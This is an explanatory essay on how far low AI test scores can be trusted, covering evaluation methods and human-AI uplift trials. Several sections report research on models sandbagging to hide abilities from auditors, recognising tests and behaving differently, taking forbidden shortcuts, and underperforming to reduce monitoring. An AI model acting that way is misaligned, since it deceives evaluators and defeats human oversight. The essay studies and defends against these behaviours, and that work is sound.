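That investigation should begin with the test. A grader with its answer key reversed would turn 35 correct answers into 15. The calculation also assumes that a system that doesn't know the answers will guess, but a language model may have a consistent misconception, such as a tendency to pick the passage with more unusual code. If the faults are mostly in ordinary-looking code, this tendency could by itself push the score well below 25. It would help to give the same questions to an earlier model that isn't suspected of underperforming, because misleading questions would probably lower that model's score too.

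A normal score on such a test is weak evidence of honesty. The company might treat 18 or fewer correct answers as suspicious, since a guesser scores that low only about 3% of the time. A model that knew every answer but deliberately got 60% of them wrong would average 20 correct, and would score 18 or fewer only about a third of the time. If it chose its answers at random, its score would not distinguish it from a model that knew nothing.

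### Comparison with related skills and earlier models

Agents that are good at one task tend to be good at related tasks. An agent that writes long working programs and explains unfamiliar code accurately ought to be able to repair some faults, so a score of zero would be odd. It would also be odd for a newer model to do worse than its predecessor on one kind of task but better on all the related ones. In the running example, if the previous version of the agent repaired 5 of the 35 faults under the same conditions, the new version's score of 6 is not odd.

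This comparison can miss a model that underperforms on everything, because that model has no gap between its skills and looks like a weaker model. It can also lead people to suspect an honest model because they expected too much of it.

Taylor and colleagues saw both problems in a game they ran between two teams. A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on at least one test and three were honest. The researchers could restore the two models' full performance, so they knew how far each was underperforming. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find out which models were which. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

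The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it judged safe to deploy was one of the two that were hiding abilities. One of the honest models was small, but the red team had padded it to appear larger. The blue team expected more of a model that size and found it suspicious that it repeated failed commands. The team's probes had flagged the model it cleared, but they also raised false alarms, so the team didn't rely on them.

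The red team had designed the game to be difficult. In an easier practice round, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues also note that a real model might have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch than models trained to underperform. Even so, the result is a reason for the company not to conclude much from a careful reading of 29 failed runs, which is a good way to find broken tools but a poor way to judge whether a plausible mistake was deliberate.

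### Fine-tuning on a few correct examples

A more powerful check is to train the model briefly on correct solutions and test it again. As Harding and Sharadin suggested, a large jump in score after very little training is a sign that the model already had the skill.

Researchers had already found that training on good examples could recover nearly all the performance that models had been trained to hide, and that poorer examples recovered less. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) also studied how well evaluators can draw out hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues added honest models to the comparison so they could also count false alarms.

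In the second phase of their game, the blue team could train the models. It took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task correctly, trained on it repeatedly, and measured the change across the whole test. This showed that the model the blue team had earlier called safe was underperforming, and that one of the honest models was not. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on the test where the other underperforming model scored below its ability, so it finished with two correct judgements out of five. The researchers later completed that experiment, and the method worked there too. In every case, training on one example restored at least the full hidden performance.

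However, honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the small reference model, which was known to be honest, gained 10 points on a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example. Even when a model was hiding some of its ability, the size of the gain could be misleading. One model gained 35 points on a set of hacking puzzles, although it had been hiding only about 13.

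A gain after fine-tuning can come from a skill the model already had or one it has just learned, and the score alone doesn't show which. Training a trusted model on the same examples helps, because its gain indicates roughly how much the examples teach. The blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement. That is sensible for finding the highest possible performance, but some of the improvement will be luck, so evaluators should be careful about how they choose the version they report.

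How much the distinction matters depends on who will use the model. If customers can fine-tune it, they can produce an ability that takes only one example, whether or not it was hidden. If they can't, the deployed model will lack skills that the evaluators taught, but it could unexpectedly use skills it was withholding. The distinction also matters because a model found sandbagging on one test may be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

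The company still has the 15 tasks it removed because their hidden tests were defective. Its engineers could write correct repairs for three of them, record every command they use, train the agent on these records and rerun it on the 35 sound tasks. If the agent then repaired 7 faults instead of 6, the difference would mean almost nothing, because two runs of the unchanged agent could easily differ by two or three tasks.

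The absence of a jump is more informative. If the agent had been hiding a success rate of 50% and the training had uncovered it, the chance of repairing 7 or fewer would be about 0.03%. A hidden rate of 30% is harder to exclude, since it would still give 7 or fewer about 13% of the time. Suppose the security team had thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was hiding a rate of around 50%, and that fine-tuning would reveal this 80% of the time. By the same reasoning as for any other failed test, its belief should now be

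$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 0.02,$$

or 2%. The 80% is a guess. The method's record in the auditing game was better than that, but it comes from two models built on the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues think that models with trained-in underperformance may give up their abilities more easily than a model acting on goals of its own.

Fine-tuning also needs correct examples, and for the hardest tasks there may be nobody who can supply them. Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied whether training can remove deliberate underperformance when the supervisors are weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* presents their result as promising. Researchers had trained the study's model to underperform, so it has the same limitation as the models in the auditing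 game. AISI adds that fine-tuning may not be feasible for open-ended work, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer, and that outside testers often don't have permission to train the model.

### Evaluation awareness in current models

To do badly in tests and well in real use, a model has to tell the two apart. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning.

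Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. These are different models, so the two rates don't show how fast any one line of models is changing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

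Mentions of being tested are an imperfect measure of how often a model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it, and mentions may increase for reasons that have little to do with recognition. The online guide *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in one of Anthropic's audits. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. But Anthropic also thinks the true rate of recognition could be higher than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, which covers the company's 2026 Risk Report. The article also relays two reasons from the report why a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would presumably lower its score on a test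 of deception, or it might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, or may change it in an unexpected direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study published in November, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects the warnings and restrictions it meets during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to the news site Infobae, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test.

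The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Their success seems to have depended on what they guessed the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen then tested whether the guess caused the difference. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

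This study measured a safety behaviour rather than a capability, so it doesn't show that these models hide what they can do. The test and real cases were also only approximately matched. But the study shows that a model can score lower in a test than in comparable real use without intending to deceive, just by misreading what the evaluator wants. The same could happen on a capability test with vague instructions, and the company can guard against it by telling the agent exactly what counts as a successful repair. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still of some use.

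*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison is tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered one environment. The added line also revealed what the benchmark measured, which makes the result easier to reconcile with Hsu and Arnesen's. Again, this is evidence about how a model behaves and only weak evidence about its skills.

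### How likely is unprompted sandbagging?

There are fairly good reasons to think that current models rarely sandbag of their own accord. The clearest demonstrations involve models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform, or scenarios they built to provoke scheming. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models would probably struggle to hide sandbagging from basic monitoring. Most low scores could also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a small token budget or a grader that rejects correct work.

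O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness: Why Frontier AI Models Are Getting Harder to Test* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. If a blue team can spend 160 hours examining a sandbagging model and conclude that it isn't sandbagging, other cases could also go undetected, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that sandbagging is rare. Monitoring also depends on models writing out their reasoning, which they may not continue to do.

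Both views can be right about different tests. A model has no obvious reason to hide its ability to repair faults in a customer's code, and it has probably had a lot of training that rewarded such repairs. For the engineering team, sandbagging is a remote possibility that hardly justifies fine-tuning the model. A test of attack skills is different, because safety training gives the model a reason to hold back, and a model with goals of its own might gain from a low score. Sandbagging is still unlikely on that test, but missing it could be serious.

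The security team should therefore run the fine-tuning check on its 40 exploit tasks, where it matters more than on the repair tasks. The reassuring result for repairs may not carry over. In the auditing game, one model underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and training it on examples from other tests barely improved its score on the puzzles. The blue team wrongly concluded from this that the model was honest.

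## Comparing test conditions with deployment conditions

If none of these checks turns up a hidden ability, the company can trust its agent's test scores, which were 0 of 35 faults repaired with 2 million tokens per attempt and 6 of 35 with 20 million. But nobody has tested the agent under the conditions planned for deployment. The engineering team plans to keep the lower cap of 2 million tokens, make 200 attempts a week, each on a different fault, and have an engineer point the agent to the right file.

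### The at-least-as-easy rule

A low score puts an upper bound on deployment capability when the test was at least as easy as deployment in every respect that matters. Evaluators already use a version of this rule to save money. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out that if a model is far from having a dangerous capability, its developer can run a strictly easier version of the full test, because a model becoming dangerous will pass the easier version first.

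In symbols, let $c$ be a list of conditions, each scored so that a higher number is more favourable, and let $p(c)$ be the success rate under them. If more favourable conditions never lower the success rate, then

$$c_{\text{test}} \ge c_{\text{deployment}} \text{ in every entry} \;\Rightarrow\; p(c_{\text{deployment}}) \le p(c_{\text{test}}),$$

and any upper bound on the success rate in the test also holds in deployment. After 0 of 35, that bound is about 8% per attempt. If deployment is easier in even one respect, the inference fails, however much harder deployment is in the others, because nobody knows how many vague fault reports cancel out one helpful engineer.

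The table compares the company's test with two uses of the agent. "Easier" and "harder" mean easier or harder than the test.

| Respect | The company's test | The engineering team's use | An attacker's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | One harness | Same | Easier: any harness |
| Time | 2 million tokens per attempt | Same | Easier: perhaps 100 million |
| Human help | None | Easier: an engineer names the right file | Easier: a skilled penetration tester |
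| Number of attempts | One per task | Easier: 200 a week in total | Easier: as many as the attacker can pay for |
| Many copies at once | One copy per task | Same | Easier: copies divide the codebase among them |
| Feedback | The program's own tests | Same | Easier: an exploit visibly works or doesn't |
| Disorder | Clear reports, stable code | Harder: vague reports, code that changes meanwhile | Harder: unfamiliar systems |
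| Active opposition | None | Same | Harder: defenders patch faults and block accounts |

For the engineering team, the engineer's help invalidates the bound because it can raise the success rate of each attempt. Making 200 attempts increases the number of repairs but doesn't change that rate. Disorder can lower the rate a lot, since the hazards that Lia and Dipta added to their simulated apps cut the average pass rate by more than half. For the security team, the lack of opposition in the test is reassuring, but an attacker has the advantage in six of the eight rows.

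The rule also assumes that favourable conditions never hurt, which is sometimes false. Models that could submit many answers to HealthBench often replaced a good one with a worse one. A change that makes a task easier for a person may make it harder for an agent. For example, copying a faulty function into its own short file saves a person a lot of reading, but may remove the surrounding code that would have shown the agent what the function was for. The OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in a tidy test than in real use, partly because they misjudged the purpose of the test.

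The company should therefore check the comparison by experiment. It could add to the test some faults that an agent has already repaired in deployment. If the agent fails most of them there, the test is harder than deployment, even if the table suggests otherwise.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such comparisons into an "evaluation contract" before anyone interprets the data. The contract states, among other things, which capability the claim is about, what the evaluators measured, how many opportunities for failure there were, and under what conditions. The paper's example is California's reports on self-driving cars, in which companies listed how often automated driving had to stop during road tests. A company with few such events may have a better car or may have chosen easier roads.

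### Why real work is often harder than a benchmark

Benchmarks usually provide easier conditions than real work, which is the best reason to trust a low score. An agent that can't repair a fault when it has a clear report, a prepared environment and an automatic grader is unlikely to do better with a vague report and a demanding reviewer. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, note that real tasks are typically more complex and varied than test items, so a deployed system will probably face combinations of demands that no test included.

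METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgement. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then read 15 of the submissions and judged none usable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, but they all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

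METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for tasks in SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, the AI rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

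Both comparisons show mainly that high scores overstate usefulness. A low score sets an upper limit on usefulness only if users also reject whatever the grader rejects. METR checked this with 31 repairs that the grader had failed, across 27 tasks, and found valid repairs on only one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in 35.5% of the tasks it covered, which is much higher than METR's figure. However, the audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's figure is probably the better guide for a weak agent that fails many sound tasks, and OpenAI's is probably better for a strong agent that fails only a few.

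"Usable as it stands" is also a strict standard. METR estimated that the 15 submissions needed an average of 42 minutes of work, compared with 1.3 hours for the original repairs. So an agent that scored 0 of 15 might still have saved a programmer about half an hour per task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they don't show that a programmer would work that fast from someone else's draft.

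Finally, the tests were harder than real work in one respect, because the agents couldn't revise a repair after a reviewer commented on it, as a programmer usually can. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the faults the maintainers found, and does not claim to have found a limit on capability. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

### When a system lacks a necessary skill

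Evaluators often test a part of a dangerous task and draw a conclusion about the whole. If an attack requires a certain skill and the model lacks it, the model can't carry out the attack. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how to do this systematically. Evaluators list the capabilities that a harm requires, test each one, turn the results into probabilities and combine them. The chance that a model can complete a route to the harm is at most the chance that it has the least likely of the required skills:

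$$P(\text{route}) \le \min_i P(\text{skill}_i).$$

The probability that an agent can carry out an attack cannot exceed the probability that it has a given required skill, whether or not the skills are independent. If the attack requires a working exploit and the security team thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent can write one, the team can conclude that the agent has at most a 5% chance of being able to carry out the attack, without testing any other step.

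*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the least sophisticated ways a system could cause harm. One example is an AI that helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior security specialist could. A system that can't help cause harm in these ways is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. The paper also says the developer should justify its proxy tasks, by asking experts or running baseline experiments, and list the ways the argument could fail.

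Showing that a skill is necessary is harder than showing that it is useful. Prunty and colleagues compare a capability to the height an athlete can jump, since someone who never clears more than two metres will fail at three. They rated test items on 18 cognitive capabilities and asked 410 employees how much each capability mattered in their work. But they point out that an importance rating doesn't show whether a system meets the minimum a job requires. An employee may call memory very important in a job that an agent with poor memory could do by keeping notes.

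The argument fails if the agent can reach the goal another way. In several runs of its 2025 comparison, METR found that the agent had located the human programmer's finished repair online, and it discarded those runs because it wanted to measure programming skill. In deployment, an agent that copies a published fix for a fault in an open-source library has still repaired the program. Similarly, an attacker's agent that can't write an exploit may find a published one that works on software its owner hasn't updated.

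With several routes, the ceiling is the sum of the ceilings for each:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{r} \min_i P(\text{skill}_{r,i}).$$

If the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent can find and use published exploits, the team's ceiling rises from 5% to 25%. This sum leaves out any route that nobody thought of, so it can be far too low. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore requires the testers to be competitive with users, and with the AI system itself, at thinking of harmful strategies.

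*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a series of increasingly realistic biology tests, from answering questions to helping a beginner in a laboratory. In one, the research organisation Future House found that models did much worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The essay treats this result as reassuring, but adds in a note that the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't. Under the at-least-as-easy rule, the result therefore doesn't limit how capable a model with web search could be. A person can also supply the missing skill. One reader doubted that lack of practical experience would stop people for long, because many people have basic laboratory skills and could teach them to others.

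How much a person can add depends on their skill. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret. They also suggest that these specialists may not use a model that is no better than they are, since they could do the work themselves. For current models, then, the most worrying users are probably those who can fill one or two gaps in the model's skills but couldn't do the whole job alone.

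### A biology trial with nine successes

Some researchers test people and AI together, since the pair may do better than either alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on proxy tasks don't always predict what happens when people work with AI. It suggests that evaluators rely on a proxy for less similar tasks only if it explains more than, say, 25% of the variation in results on similar ones. This is a sensible check of relevance, but it can't establish an upper bound on capability. If a proxy is always harder than the real task, its results could explain all the variation in the real ones and still understate them.

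*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

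In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been almost equal, and with two more the AI group would have been ahead. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

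A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the rates they observed were lower. At those rates, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

A null result from such a trial is still evidence, though weak. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI has no effect and that AI doubles the odds. If they learn only that the difference was not significant, their belief in the doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. If they also learn the actual counts, it should fall to about 30%, because the AI group did slightly worse.

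Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 53 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, against 42 of 76 in the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably gave a modest benefit, but it may have had no effect. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

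The trial also does not show the most that people could do with those models. It was easier than real conditions in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. It was harder in others, because the participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, nobody could help them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

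### Programmers working with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known trial in software, studied only 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

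At that time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so benchmark scores were a poor guide to how useful the models would be to these programmers. Becker and colleagues found signs that the programmers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliable output contributed to the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI may speed programmers up in other settings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a task set by the researchers, though the estimate had a wide confidence interval.

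The slowdown also shows how extra help can fail to improve results. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so it would not have slowed down anyone who judged correctly when it would help. The engineering team has to allow for its own staff making similar misjudgements.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so someone who looked only for statistical significance would report no effect for either group, although the data from the returning programmers are also compatible with AI saving more than a third of their time.

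The second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so AI probably helped less than usual with the tasks that remained. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and programmers, using assumptions chosen to favour high values.

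Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't settle the matter either. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025 and had doubled it by March 2026. Participants in the first trial, which was under way in March 2025, were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, but METR suspects that the survey estimates are too high.

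### Two hundred attempts a week

The company's result of 0 out of 35 doesn't set an upper limit on how often the agent could succeed once an engineer names the right file. The weak agent described earlier gets each of five steps right 30% of the time. At 200 attempts a week, it would complete about one repair every two weeks by itself, and about three if someone else did the first step.

The company should therefore rerun the 35 tasks with the right file named. Suppose the agent repairs 4 of them, or 11%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 27%. For a single attempt, this test is at least as easy as the engineering team's use in every row of the table, so the rule applies. The team should expect at most about 54 repairs a week that would pass such tests, and more likely 23 or fewer.

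Even 23 repairs a week might not be worth having. If an engineer spends 4 minutes finding the right file and 6 minutes reading the agent's proposal for each attempt, 200 attempts take 33 hours. If the faults were like those in METR's 2025 comparison, each of the 23 good repairs would save 1.3 hours of programming but need 26 minutes of finishing. The net saving from those repairs would be about 20 hours, so the team would lose 13 hours a week overall. It would break even if automatic tests rejected about three-quarters of the wrong repairs before anyone read them.

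The security team needs a different test, because an attacker has many advantages that the agent lacked in the original one. The agent should have to find and exploit a fault, and it should have the tools, budget and skilled help of the strongest attacker the team can't rule out. Naming the file is fair here too, since a published security update often shows which file changed. If the agent still fails on undefended private copies, the score is an upper bound for attackers with those resources.

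The bound may still be too high to be reassuring. The agent failed all 35 attempts in this easier test, but it could still succeed on up to 8% of attempts. An attacker who made 200 attempts a week could then get up to 16 successful exploits. To bring the bound down to one exploit a week, the security team would need about 600 independent attempts without a success.

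## How long a low score stays valid

A low score, even one based on 600 failures in a row, is evidence only about the agent as it was during the test. People may later find better tools and prompts for the same model, or the provider may update the model without changing its name. A new model may also replace it while people still cite the old result as evidence of what "AI" can do. The score may then still be accurate, but for a system few people still use.

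### Better tools for the same model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements, their term for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Examples include teaching it to use a web browser, writing a better prompt, and generating many answers and picking the best. Different benchmarks use different units, so they converted each improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

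$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a copy trained to judge solutions selected which one to submit. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model trained with about 26 times as much compute as the smaller model, so the method raised the score by more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as it did without the method.

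Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. People who could not afford to train a leading model could therefore still improve one considerably after its developer had tested it.

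The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have picked benchmarks that made their techniques look good. The measure also becomes enormous on any benchmark where extra training compute barely helps. One combination of techniques came out at 1,200,000 on a set of maths problems, which is too large to take literally. Gains probably don't multiply, so the combined gain from two enhancements with gains of 5 each may be much less than 25.

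The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step improved performance more than a ninefold increase in compute would have, and current reasoning models do it unprompted. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to the training that produces such models. Its central estimate was that this training improves performance as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute, within a range from no gain to a hundredfold increase. Epoch called the estimates highly uncertain because it had few models to compare and had to guess which reasoning model came from which base model.

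More recent evidence suggests that a better harness now helps weak models more than strong ones. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding hand-built structure, such as search trees or separate planners and workers, often made strong agents worse at machine-learning engineering. It hypothesizes that developers now train models directly in the cycle of planning, running and debugging that harnesses used to manage. Strong models can still gain a lot from a better harness if the old one lacked something they needed, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

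By contrast, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, when stronger models wrote its harness. Harnesses that it wrote for itself helped much less. A low score for a weak model can therefore go out of date when someone releases a stronger model, even if the weak model hasn't changed.

### Updates under the same name

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a provider update that changed a result. AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). The newer version finished the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who had concluded from tests of the earlier version that Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling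 Tower" would soon have been wrong about a model with the same name.

The company should ask its provider for a fixed, dated version of the model and record that version next to the score. If the provider won't offer one, the company can run a small check every week, for example on 10 of the 35 tasks that the agent failed with 2 million tokens. If an update raised the agent's success rate on these tasks to 20%, the chance of seeing at least one repair would be 89%, but if it raised the rate to only 5%, the chance would be 40%. A repair in the weekly check is a good reason to rerun the whole test, but a week without one is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

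### Why open weights need a larger margin

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured score and the level of concern, to allow for what the test missed and for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues thought developers might need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use a model and can block risky enhancements. Developers can do this with a hosted model, which runs on their own computers. They can also retest the model when a better harness appears, restrict it, or withdraw it.

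Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this as having "no undo button". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to oppose stricter limits.

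How long a low score stays valid depends partly on who can modify the model. A well-resourced team can fine-tune the weights to remove safeguards or add skills, then publish the result for people who couldn't have done the work themselves. The relevant score is therefore the one the most capable outsider could get from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning. It cites research in which the best tamper-resistant methods for removing knowledge withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

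Tse and colleagues don't put a number on the extra margin, but an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose a developer sets its level of concern at a time horizon of 16 hours, measured at 50% reliability. Suppose also that better tools double the horizon of an unchanged model once a year. If the developer hosts the model, retests it every four months and needs two months to respond to a bad result, it has to allow for six months of improvement. Its limit is then

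$$\frac{16}{2^{0.5}} \approx 11.3 \text{ hours}.$$

If the developer publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years, it has to allow for three doublings, which reduces the limit to 2 hours. One doubling a year is a guess, but the limit is lower for the open-weight model at any positive rate of improvement.

One objection to the 2-hour limit is that it ignores other models. By the time better tools bring an old open-weight model up to 16 hours, newer models may have reached that level years earlier, and the old one would add little risk. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend comparing each release with existing models, but they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases that each looked acceptable on their own.

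*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) deals with both problems. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, researchers fine-tuned it for harmful uses in biology and cyber attacks. They concluded that the release would add little risk, but admitted that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. They also advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk, because a series of small steps could otherwise lead to a dangerous model.

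Developers can delay needing the larger margin by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its model GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Old results as evidence about "AI"

Many published studies tested models that were behind the best ones available at the time. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers, published from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to read and classify the papers, and checked samples of its work by hand. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks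 into one number.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The model in a paper can trail the frontier because it is old or because the researchers chose the cheaper of two current models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers published in the first quarter of 2026.

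The 10.45 figure depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The median is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and have a score on the index, the median is 3.52. That figure needs no assumption about dates, but it may not be typical, because researchers who report their test dates may also choose models more carefully.

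According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 10.45 points is about eight months of progress and 3.52 points is about three. The gap keeps growing after the test because a paper's results stay the same while models improve. If the tests for a typical paper were run in October 2025 and the paper was published in April 2026, someone reading it in October 2026 would be reading about a model about 25 points behind the best one then available.

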